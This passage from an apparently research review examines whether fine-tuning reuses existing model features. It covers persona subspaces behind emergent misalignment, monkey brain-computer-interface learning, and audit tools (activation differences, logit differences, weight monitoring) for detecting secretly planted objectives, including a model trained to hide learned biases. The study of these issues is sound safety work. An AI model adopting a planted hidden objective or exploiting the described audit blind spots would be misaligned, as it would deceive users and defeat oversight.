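Most of these studies find features by comparing a normal model with a misaligned one. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, which tests more directly whether the structure was already there.

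The model first writes an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processes the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer is identical both times, any difference in the model's activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains (code, medicine, finance and extreme sports) and kept the four strongest directions in each.

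The four subspaces overlapped substantially. Nadaf measures overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 1 if they are identical. The average across domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the overlap expected by chance between two four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions (4/5,120, or about 0.0008). Almost any consistent instruction would far exceed chance, so this ratio is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. A more useful finding is that the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, so it isn't simply a measure of tone.

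Nadaf then removed or added the persona subspace at different times. The table shows the share of misaligned answers across 83 groups of prompts.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with normal fine-tuning; 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Stop the weights updating along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% without this restriction |
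| Remove the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning | 36% less misalignment | 1.6% more when removing a random subspace |
| Add the subspace to the model before any fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment from a random vector of the same size |

The effect of adding the subspace increased with the dose, from 0.3 to 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. The subspace overlaps considerably with the assistant persona, so it might represent that persona in general. To test this, Nadaf repeated the removal with the assistant direction left intact, and misalignment still fell to zero.

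Removing the subspace after training left about two thirds of the misalignment. This result is harder to explain by simple reuse, because if fine-tuning had only made the model activate this subspace more, removing it should have eliminated most of the misalignment. Either the finished model has other ways of producing the behaviour, or removal works less well after training.

Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights, and none worked. The first was meant to separate the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad character, but it damaged the portrayal more than the disposition. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight difference ΔW, but this component made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and removing it did not reduce broad misalignment. The third changed the weights so that they could no longer write directly into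 the subspace. Adding the persona vector to the edited model still brought the misalignment back at the same dose as before, and about 97 per cent of the direction that Nadaf extracted from the edited model lay in the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

All three edits relied on the assumption that the weights responsible for the behaviour write along the same directions that appear in the activations. But the edited directions overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict, which Nadaf gives as the reason the edits had no effect. Nadaf separately used the weight updates of misaligned models to identify a set of directions in which fine-tuning concentrated its changes. Nadaf constrained this set during training, with some success, but never edited it afterwards or measured its overlap with the persona subspace. The failed edits therefore show that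 editing weights along activation directions doesn't work, but an edit that targets other directions still might.

Another experiment, by Nadaf, tested the two explanations directly. If training shifts a feature representing the author, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount on one subject. Nadaf kept the number of training tokens fixed and measured how much the log-probability of harmful answers rose. Training on four domains together raised it 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than merging four separately trained adapters did, and 13.0 nats more than training on equally varied harmless data did. This weakly favours the inference explanation. The gain fell short of the threshold Nadaf had set in advance, and the comparison with the merged adapters changed sign when the measure also included the probability of good answers. Misaligned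 answers were also not reliably more common after training on four domains than on one.

### What the subspace study leaves open

All of Nadaf's results come from one model with 14 billion weights and one training method, LoRA. The strongest results are also hard to interpret, because removing the subspace during training eliminated the narrow behaviour as well as the broad misalignment. The score for harmful answers in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to zero, and a model that learns nothing harmful will not generalise harm to other subjects. The intervention may have removed the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, and Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play such a character. Most of the narrow skill survived in BLOCK-EM, so it is better evidence that the broad misalignment has a separate cause.

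Adding the subspace made the model give reckless answers, which is unsurprising. The directions came from telling the model that the speaker was reckless, so adding them is much like giving it that instruction. As with the steering vectors discussed earlier, the experiment shows that the later layers can act on the directions, but not that fine-tuning produces the behaviour in the same way.

Nadaf's fine-tuning runs also did not reproduce the pattern that originally suggested an author feature. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version. If anything, this order is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

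The expected difference did appear in a more sensitive measurement. Nadaf computed the first training step on each dataset and measured how much it favoured harmful answers over good ones on unrelated prompts. The step for insecure code favoured harmful answers more than the step for the educational version in 69 per cent of prompt groups, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect that the two datasets shared. The step for ordinary harmless chat favoured harmful answers more than either. Intent therefore seems to have a small effect on the first step when the code is the same, but how much that step favours harmful answers is a poor indicator of whether a dataset is harmful.

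The subspace's origin is also unclear. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, so chat training might have created or sharpened it. That matters for whether pretraining supplied the structure, but not for whether it existed before the narrow fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tested a larger Qwen2.5 model without chat training and found that a classifier based on a similar persona direction scored about 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is some evidence that pretraining can supply such structure, though they caution that the pretraining data may have included text by aligned assistants.

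### When pushing against the persona makes things worse

Drake and Eberstadt also found the opposite effect in a 7-billion-parameter model when they updated all its weights to train it on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering it away from the persona direction during training raised the figure to 49.7 per cent. The increase appeared in all three training runs, while steering along random directions left misalignment at or below the unsteered level.

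The contrast with Nadaf's result makes sense if the model compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the training data requires a persona strength of 3. If researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the model must learn a strength of 5, which remains when the subtraction stops. If they instead remove the whole component, its strength is zero whatever the model learns, so increasing it cannot reduce the loss. Both results therefore fit the idea that harmful fine-tuning uses a persona direction, but the models, training methods and data also differed.

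One experiment relevant to the construction view compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on insecure code, using a model with 32 billion weights. With LoRA at rank 1, 10.4 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, it was only 0.3 per cent, although the model learned to write insecure code. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

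Drake and Eberstadt argue that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build one. They tested this by measuring how the training loss changed as they pushed the activations towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, the push lowered the loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, it made almost no difference, so the model had learned to predict insecure code by some other means. Misalignment also stayed near zero at every checkpoint they tested, which makes it unlikely that the model adopted the persona early and suppressed it later.

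But nobody has located the dedicated mechanism. The model might have learned insecure code by strengthening its existing knowledge of bad programming habits, which would mean it reused a different feature. Full fine-tuning on secure code caused a similar shift away from the persona, so the shift isn't specific to insecure code. The pattern also depends on the model and the data. Smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misaligned about 22 per cent of the time. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already close enough to general misalignment that training on it leads there anyway, though their direct measurements of this distance were weak.

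Their results also cast doubt on a single universal misalignment feature. After correcting for directions in which all activations vary a lot, they found a similarity of 0.27 between the persona directions for code and medicine, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 among three misaligned models, but compared the overall shifts in their activations and used a different correction. Some overlap seems well established, but its measured size depends heavily on the method.

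### What connects the old feature to new inputs

A persona feature that existed before fine-tuning explains much of what a misaligned model does. GPT-4o had already learned from other text what a villain would say about money or political power, so fine-tuning didn't have to teach it. But the original GPT-4o had the same feature and didn't behave like a villain when a user said they were bored. Fine-tuning must have changed when the feature becomes active, or how strongly the rest of the model responds to it.

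That change could be as simple as adding the same vector to every answer, which would strengthen an existing feature without teaching the model to detect anything. The success of steering shows that this would be enough to produce broad misalignment, and uniform training data make it an easy solution to find. Alternatively, fine-tuning could have connected the persona to the assistant's role, as Vetter and colleagues suggest, or to particular kinds of question. That would be a new trigger or rewiring, in the first section's terms.

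Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by averaging what a LoRA adapter adds to the activations over a wide range of ordinary prompts, then using that fixed average in place of the adapter. Wang, Engels and colleagues similarly replaced adapters with single vectors. If the model remained broadly misaligned, fine-tuning would mostly have amplified an existing feature. If the misalignment disappeared, it would depend on how the adapter responds to different inputs, and researchers could look for what the adapter detects.

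The same test should measure the narrow skill separately from the broad behaviour, because they may have different causes. BLOCK-EM largely prevented broad misalignment while preserving bad financial advice, and full fine-tuning taught a Qwen model to write insecure code with hardly any broad misalignment. A single training run could therefore strengthen an existing persona feature and also build new machinery for the narrow task. Finding the persona feature would explain the broad behaviour but not how the model learned the narrow skill.

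## What studies of learning in brains say about reuse

Neuroscientists also study whether animals learn a skill by putting existing patterns of brain activity to new uses or by producing new patterns. Monkeys mostly reuse existing patterns during an hour or two of practice, but can produce new ones after a week or more. These experiments are a useful comparison for fine-tuning because the researchers knew in advance which patterns would solve the task, which researchers rarely know for a language model.

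### A task with known solutions

When a monkey learns a new arm movement, many neurons change their activity. It is hard to tell which changes matter, because nobody knows exactly how that activity moves the arm. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem. Electrodes record from the motor cortex, which helps control voluntary movement, and a program called a decoder turns the recorded activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The experimenters choose the decoder, so they know exactly which patterns of activity would move the cursor to a target. They can also change the decoder and watch the monkey adjust.

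Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with two rhesus macaques. They recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes at a time, each of which could pick up several nearby neurons. Each monkey got juice if it moved the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets within 7.5 seconds.

With 90 electrodes, the activity at any moment is a list of 90 numbers, or a point in a 90-dimensional space. But neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another, so their activity rises and falls together, and the points stay close to a much smaller space. Neuroscientists call this space the neural manifold. Sadtler and colleagues described it with the model

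u = Λz + μ + noise,

where u is the list of 90 activities, z is a list of ten numbers called factors, μ is the average activity, and Λ is a matrix with 90 rows and ten columns. The manifold consists of the patterns that the ten factors can produce. A factor is loosely comparable to a feature direction in a language model, although a single factor need not stand for anything. The number ten was a choice, since estimates for individual days ranged from 4 to 16. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, points out that different methods of finding such patterns also make different assumptions, which can affect the conclusions.

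A toy case with two neurons shows why the manifold matters. Let x₁ and x₂ be the neurons' activity relative to its average, and suppose a shared input always makes them equal. The manifold is then the line x₁ = x₂. If the decoder sets the cursor's velocity to x₁ + x₂, the monkey can easily move it left or right. Changing the decoder to −(x₁ + x₂) reverses the cursor's direction, but the monkey can compensate by producing its old "left" pattern whenever it wants to go right. If the new decoder is x₁ − x₂, the cursor stays still until the monkey can make the two neurons fire differently.

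For a within-manifold change, Sadtler and colleagues shuffled the ten factors before converting them into velocity, so the monkey could regain control by using its usual patterns for different movements. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the electrodes, so good control required combinations of activity that the neurons did not normally show.

### An hour or two of practice

The monkeys had up to 600 attempts with each new decoder. They generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but improved little in the 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the researchers restored the original decoder after a within-manifold session, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it, a sign that they had learned something else in the meantime. They showed no such setback after an outside-manifold session.

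To rule out the possibility that the outside-manifold decoders were simply harder, Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of decoder for how badly they disrupted control at first and how much individual neurons would have to change. For the first monkey, though, the outside-manifold solutions were spread over about 39 dimensions instead of ten, so there was more space to search. For the second, the researchers shuffled the electrodes in ten groups, which gave the same number of possible shuffles as for the ten factors (10!, or 3,628,800). This monkey still learned the within-manifold decoders much better.

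A monkey could solve a within-manifold task with activity patterns it had never produced, because its usual activity fills only part of the manifold. In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) therefore looked at what changed in 48 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys. In one session, the monkey reached every target with the original decoder, in 0.88 seconds on average. It reached the target in only 18 per cent of its first 50 attempts with the new decoder. At its best after practice, it again reached every target, but took 1.88 seconds.

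The researchers worked out what three ways of learning would look like.

- Realignment: the monkey produces new patterns inside the manifold that work best with the new decoder.
- Rescaling: the monkey varies its activity more along factors that now have less effect on the cursor, and less along factors that now have more.
- Reassociation: the monkey keeps the same set of patterns but uses them for different movements.

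Reassociation fitted best, because the overall set of patterns hardly changed and patterns that had gone with one intended movement now went with another. Reassociation also correctly predicted that the monkeys would stay slower than with the original decoder. Realignment would have made them much faster than they actually were.

In the first section's terms, reassociation links old patterns to new triggers, while rescaling strengthens or weakens the patterns. Both are forms of reuse, but people who describe fine-tuning as turning features up and down have something like rescaling in mind, which isn't mainly what the monkeys did.

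The fit was not perfect. In 33 of the 48 sessions, the original manifold accounted for at least 90 per cent as much of the variation in activity after learning as before, but in the other 15 it accounted for less. Monkeys also tended to improve slightly more in sessions where their activity spread along the directions used by the new decoder, as realignment predicts.

A monkey may not need to change its motor cortex to reassign patterns. If the cursor veers right, the monkey can aim further left, and other brain areas will then send the motor cortex different inputs. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, found evidence consistent with this when they rotated the cursor's movement by 30 degrees. Two monkeys adapted within a session of 300 attempts. Activity changed both in the neurons that controlled the cursor and in neurons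 with no connection to the decoder, even in a separate area, the parietal cortex. A new aim would have this effect because it changes the planning of the whole movement.

But monkeys do not always learn this way. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, only four recorded units controlled the cursor, and each pushed it in an arbitrarily chosen direction. Across eight arrangements in two monkeys, these units mostly shifted their preferred directions towards the assigned ones and responded more strongly. In only one arrangement, the other neurons' preferred directions rotated together, as they would if the monkey had changed its aim. This looks more like retuning and strengthening individual neurons than reassigning whole patterns. But the change in the four units could still be part of a pattern that the larger population already produced.

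### New patterns over days

Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys more time. In the summary of their 2019 paper, which Bownds (2019), in *Re-skilling the brain*, reprints, they report that the animals learned "by generating new neural activity patterns" over several days. A patent filing, *Method of incremental training to create new patterns of physiological control signals* (2021), describes an experiment of the same design with two monkeys and about 90 electrodes. In 15 runs of 6 to 16 days each, the monkeys approached an outside-manifold decoder in steps. Each intermediate decoder was the mixture

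(1 − a/5) × original decoder + (a/5) × new decoder,

with a rising through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5.

The toy case suggests why changing the decoder in steps might help. If the original decoder is x₁ + x₂ and the new one is x₁ − x₂, the first mixture is x₁ + 0.6x₂. When both neurons are at 1, the cursor moves at 1.6, so the old pattern still works. If x₁ rises to 1.1 and x₂ falls to 0.9, the cursor speeds up to 1.64. The monkey gets a little feedback about which new pattern to produce, and can still reach targets while it learns.

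The monkeys needed both the steps and the extra days. Several days of practice without steps gave inconsistent results, and going through all the steps in one day did not work. But a single day also allowed far fewer attempts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the monkeys needed more practice or more time, perhaps including sleep.

To detect new patterns, the researchers took the activity each monkey had produced with the original decoder and calculated how it would have moved the cursor with the new one. They drew a boundary around 95 per cent of the resulting velocities. After training, any velocity well outside the boundary must have come from a pattern the monkey had not produced before. Such velocities became more common over the days and moved further beyond the boundary. On days when they were further out, the cursor tended to make better progress towards its target (correlation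 0.40). Signals from implanted electrodes drift from day to day, which could make old patterns look new, but drift alone is unlikely to send the cursor towards the target.

Some of the new patterns lay within the manifold. For some targets, the monkeys kept the old correlations between neurons but pushed the neurons' activity beyond its previous range. For others, they changed which neurons fired together. The changed correlations are the closer parallel to new machinery in a model. But a model can write the result of an old computation along a different direction, and similarly, activity in a new direction doesn't prove that the brain computes something new.

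Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) also found that after monkeys learned a new task, the neural activity they used for a familiar task kept a trace of that learning, though they performed the familiar task no worse. In a fine-tuned model, a difference in activations on ordinary text may likewise have no visible effect on its answers. But Gurnani and Cayco-Gajic (2023) note that the manifold underlying a stable behaviour can last for years.

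In people, researchers have seen brain activity change shape within two hours, though with a much coarser measurement. In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 21 adults and gave each person one of three decoders. The first responded to a signal that normally accompanies imagined hand movements. The second moved a tail on the screen and required a signal that people do not naturally produce when they try to move their feet or pay attention. After every block of 20 attempts, the researchers recalibrated the third decoder to fit the person's current activity.

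With the hand decoder, the two mental states people had to produce, rest and imagined movement, moved further apart along the relevant signal. With the tail decoder, the manifold changed shape to fit the unnatural rule. Neither change appeared with the recalibrated decoder, presumably because the decoder adapted instead, leaving people with less to learn. Dai and colleagues saw something comparable in fine-tuning, where new facts stopped spreading through a model's layers once the model could answer the training questions.

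These results are compatible with the slow learning in monkeys. A scalp signal sums the activity of about ten million neurons, so it can change while the patterns among individual neurons stay the same. Iwama and colleagues also compressed the signals into a map that kept only about 20 per cent of the variance in the features their decoders used.

### Why leaving the manifold is slow

One possible explanation is that new patterns require larger changes to the connections between neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar found this in a simulated network (*Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*). But Feulner and Clopath (2021) found no such difference in another network (*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*), and their results suggest a different explanation.

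They trained an artificial network on a version of the cursor task, changed the decoder, and then retrained the network's internal connections. To do this, they had to convert an error in the cursor's velocity, e, into an error for each neuron. If D is the decoder matrix, the correct conversion is

D⁺e,

where D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, a matrix that works backwards from velocities to neural activity. With this exact signal, the network learned within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders equally well, and its weights changed by about the same amount.

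A brain has no direct access to D⁺. When Feulner and Clopath added noise to the signal, sent it to only some neurons, or allowed only some connections to change, within-manifold learning worked better than outside-manifold learning. They also had the network estimate the signal by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movements. For within-manifold decoders, six attempts gave almost as good an estimate as 50. The method failed for outside-manifold decoders unless the researchers introduced the new decoder in steps, as in the monkey experiments.

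In the two-neuron example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the decoder computes x₁ − x₂, the cursor never moves. Trying the old patterns therefore gives the network no feedback that one neuron's activity should rise and the other's should fall. On this account, the monkeys have difficulty because the right change is hard to discover, even if their neurons could make it easily.

In this simulation too, we can learn little about reuse from the size of the weight change. Within-manifold retraining changed the network's weights as much as outside-manifold retraining did, but left its activity largely in the original manifold.

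### Recycled areas, shared parts and new synapses

In 2007, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a broader theory of reuse, called neuronal recycling. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for a brain area to have evolved for reading. Yet in people who can read, written words activate much the same part of the left visual cortex, whatever the script. Dehaene and Cohen argue that learning to read takes over circuits that evolved for recognising other shapes, and that those circuits limit what kinds of writing people can easily learn. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) also describes Golub and colleagues' result as recycling, but that is a different claim. The monkeys kept the same patterns of activity, whereas learning to read uses the same brain area but makes its neurons respond to letters and words that meant nothing to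 the reader before.

Neuronal recycling is therefore weaker support for the reuse view than its name suggests. Dehaene and colleagues later scanned the brains of ten children and found that responses to words appeared mainly in places that had not yet specialised strongly in anything else, while the neighbouring responses to faces remained. This is closer to the toy XOR network, where fine-tuning gave a new function to a neuron that had been doing little.

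Other experiments show brains reusing parts of one task in another. Tafazoli and colleagues trained monkeys to judge either the colour or the shape of an image and to answer with an eye movement. The monkeys' brains represented colour in the same subspace, a small set of directions in neural activity, across tasks that involved colour, and tasks that used the same eye movements also shared a subspace for those movements. The brain could therefore combine an old judgement with a different response, which resembles rewiring more than strengthening. The monkeys already knew the tasks well, though, so the experiment shows more about how a brain combines parts it has learned than about how it learns them.

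Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo found a similar arrangement in artificial recurrent networks trained on many tasks. When several tasks needed the same pattern of activity, such as one that holds a value in memory, the networks reused it. The researchers call these patterns dynamical motifs. Disabling the units behind a motif specifically impaired the tasks that used it. A network that already had suitable motifs could learn a new task faster by recombining them.

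Learning builds new structures at synapses, the connections between neurons. In 2009, Xu and colleagues trained mice to reach for seeds and saw new dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons where many synapses form, within an hour of the first training session. In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used a light-sensitive protein to mark spines that grew stronger while mice learned to balance on a turning rod. Shrinking the marked spines with light made the mice lose much of the skill, but shrinking spines marked during a different task did not. The protein marked old spines that had strengthened as well as new ones, so the experiment does not show that the skill depended on new synapses alone.

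New synapses can set off old patterns of activity. Suppose new synapses connect neurons that are active when a monkey intends to move up with neurons that used to take part only in moving left. The intention to move up can then activate the existing pattern for moving left. A researcher could correctly report new structure after counting dendritic spines, or reuse after recording activity. Similarly, a changed weight in a fine-tuned model may only give an old feature a new trigger.

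### How far the comparison goes

The clearest similarity is in timing. Monkeys reassigned old patterns within a session but took days to produce new ones. In Boursier and Flammarion's analysis of fine-tuning, the network also adjusts how it uses old features before it forms the missing one. Gradual training may help in both cases, since Shapiro taught a language model to repeat a step by first grading every step and later grading only the final answer. But slow drift in a fine-tuned model's representations is a poor match, because in Luo and colleagues' experiments the drift came from noise and the model learned nothing useful from it.

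The similarity in timing is another reason to inspect a model at several points during fine-tuning. But we can't convert days of a monkey's practice into training steps, so we can't use the monkey experiments to predict when a model would start to build new features, or whether a typical narrow run lasts long enough for that.

Brains and models differ most in how they learn. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each trainable weight would affect the loss. This is much closer to the exact error signal in Feulner and Clopath's simulation than to anything neuroscientists have found in a brain. If a poor error signal keeps monkeys' neural activity within its existing manifold, full fine-tuning may not have that limitation.

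Restricted fine-tuning might behave more like the monkeys, because limiting which connections could change also favoured old patterns in the simulation. This fits one of Drake and Eberstadt's results, in which a small LoRA adapter trained on insecure code relied on an existing persona, while full fine-tuning mostly did not. Reinforcement learning, with its noisy rewards, might also favour reuse, as Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest. That parallel is looser because the noise is in the reward, and the gradient still passes that reward back precisely through the whole network.

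Recordings from brains also cover very little. The electrodes picked up about 90 signals from an area with millions of neurons, and Sadtler and colleagues estimated each day's manifold from about 1,400 samples of 45 milliseconds, or roughly a minute of activity. A pattern that never appeared in that minute could be common when the monkey climbs or eats. As with crosscoders, a pattern that looks new may only have been unused in the sample. The monkeys' slow progress is some evidence against this, since an animal that could already produce the right pattern might find it sooner. But it could also have the pattern and not know when to use it.

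Researchers can test for reuse much more directly in a language model than in a brain. They can keep an exact copy of the base model, run it on as much text as they like, and check whether it already has the supposedly new feature. They can also swap activations between the two models or undo part of the training. They can't restore a monkey's brain to its state before training. Evidence from brains can therefore suggest what to look for in a fine-tuned model, but a direct experiment on the model should count for more if the results conflict.

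Researchers could repeat the monkey experiment on a language model. They would first find the main directions along which a middle layer's activations vary on ordinary text. They would then use a fixed decoder to turn that layer's activations into yes-or-no answers, and fine-tune the earlier layers to answer simple questions through it. Finally, they would change the decoder, either within those main directions or outside them, and count how many more training steps the model needed to adapt.

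Feulner and Clopath's simulation predicts that full fine-tuning would learn within-manifold and outside-manifold changes about equally well, and that within-manifold changes would become relatively easier as fewer weights could be trained. If full fine-tuning were much slower outside the manifold, that would be evidence that pretraining itself pushes models towards reuse, even with an exact error signal. If it were equally fast for both, the monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold changes would be no reason to expect reuse in a fully fine-tuned model.

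## What this means for detecting an objective planted by fine-tuning

Suppose someone has secretly fine-tuned a shopping assistant to steer customers towards one brand. An auditor checking the model for a planted objective may need different tools depending on whether fine-tuning reused existing features or built new ones.

On the reuse view, the base model already had features for the brand and for sales talk, and fine-tuning made them more active. An auditor should be able to detect these features with a probe or a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. But they are also active when a customer mentions the brand or asks for help writing an advert, so their activity alone doesn't reveal an objective. The auditor has to show that they are more active than they should be, for example by comparing their activity with the base model's on the same text.

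If fine-tuning creates new machinery, the objective might depend on something the base model never computed, such as whether a customer is likely to look at other shops. A dictionary trained on the base model would have no entry for that. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models could reveal a change, but the auditor might still not know what it meant.

Detection also depends on whether the change shows up in the model's activations on ordinary text. A fixed vector that fine-tuning adds to every activation shows up there whatever it represents, but a feature that is active only after a secret phrase may not, whether fine-tuning created the feature or reused an existing one.

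### Reading the difference in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method that looks for such traces. The auditor needs the model from before fine-tuning and the one from after, but not the fine-tuning data or a guess about the objective.

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
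2. At each position j, compute the average difference, δⱼ = average of hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base). Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, which leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.
3. Turn each δⱼ into words. The simplest way, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the vector. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector at the end of a prompt in which words are simply repeated, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Patchscope gave better results.
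4. Steer the fine-tuned model with δⱼ while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. Patchscope ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely tokens. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

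They tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers and had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of organisms for which each agent reached a given grade.

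| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With ADL | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

ADL clearly helped, but the agent could get a grade of 2 for a model with false beliefs about baking just by identifying baking as the topic. Higher grades required identifying specific false claims, such as the advice to bake at 450°F, and the agent reached grade 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms. An auditor using ADL is therefore much more likely to learn the topic of the training data than exactly what the model learned from them.

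The auditor may not need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. In a test with five false-fact datasets and two chat models, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. The agent did about as well as with the exact starting model, even though the difference also included all the effects of chat training.

### Are the test models too easy?

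Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on every input. To test this, they replaced only the part of three fine-tuned models' activations that lay along δ with the base models' values. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a side effect of uniform data. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions harmed it about as much.

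The trace is therefore much like the fixed vector in the steering-vector argument. Since Patchscope and steering can turn it into sensible words, it probably strengthens features that the model already had. But it could be a by-product of training, separate from whatever produces the planted behaviour. ADL's success is evidence that narrow fine-tuning reuses existing features, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also builds new machinery.

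Most of the trace disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web documents to the 40,000 documents containing the false facts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 web documents, no agent averaged more than grade 2. The false beliefs mostly survived, though they weakened noticeably in one Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The researchers therefore caution that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

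*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this concern with 61 small model organisms. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The study used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well the interpretability tools worked still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the original model. Some models learned the quirk from altered data in an ordinary stage of post-training, which is more realistic than a separate training run at the end. The tools often worked less well on these models.

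This is good evidence that a tool's success on one set of model organisms may not carry over to another, although all the models had only about a billion weights. *How to train your model organism* (2026) raises the related problem that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and so distort tests of interpretability tools.

### Reading the difference in outputs

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, doesn't require access to activations. It compares logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method computes

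Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

The ranking can reveal changes that are almost impossible to notice in conversation. If fine-tuning raises the chance of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write the word out of place. But its logit has risen by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), which could easily put it near the top of the ranking.

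Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL as they added ordinary text to the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of ordinary text to false-fact documents, up to 2:1, and the agent that used its results also scored higher. The comparison covered only one family of models, Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false baking facts, and used the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the Patchscope version.

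A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and had then learned to hide this. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The results also depended on the text the researchers used. One claim was about colour words in Spanish, and colour words became prominent only when that text was multilingual.

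This result is promising, but the researchers matched the tokens to claims they already knew. An auditor without a list of the claims would have to work out what "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin" had in common. Some matches could also be luck, since common words such as "math" and "population" could fit any of 52 claims. Running the method on a similar model without the false claims would show how many matches to expect by chance.

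Innocent fine-tuning can also produce a striking list of top tokens. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the list included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which are typical of written reasoning. In many of the models trained on a mixture of false facts and web text, pornographic words rose in the ranking, which an auditor could easily mistake for something sinister. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text may have undone some earlier suppression of such words.

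### Reading the weight difference

The weight difference ΔW doesn't depend on which text the auditor chooses, so it might reveal a behaviour that ordinary text never activates. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitored activations along the output directions of ΔW's strongest rank-one components to flag behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

In every layer, the monitor takes the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. It records how closely activations from normal conversations align with each direction. When a new input's alignment with a direction falls outside the range seen so far, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

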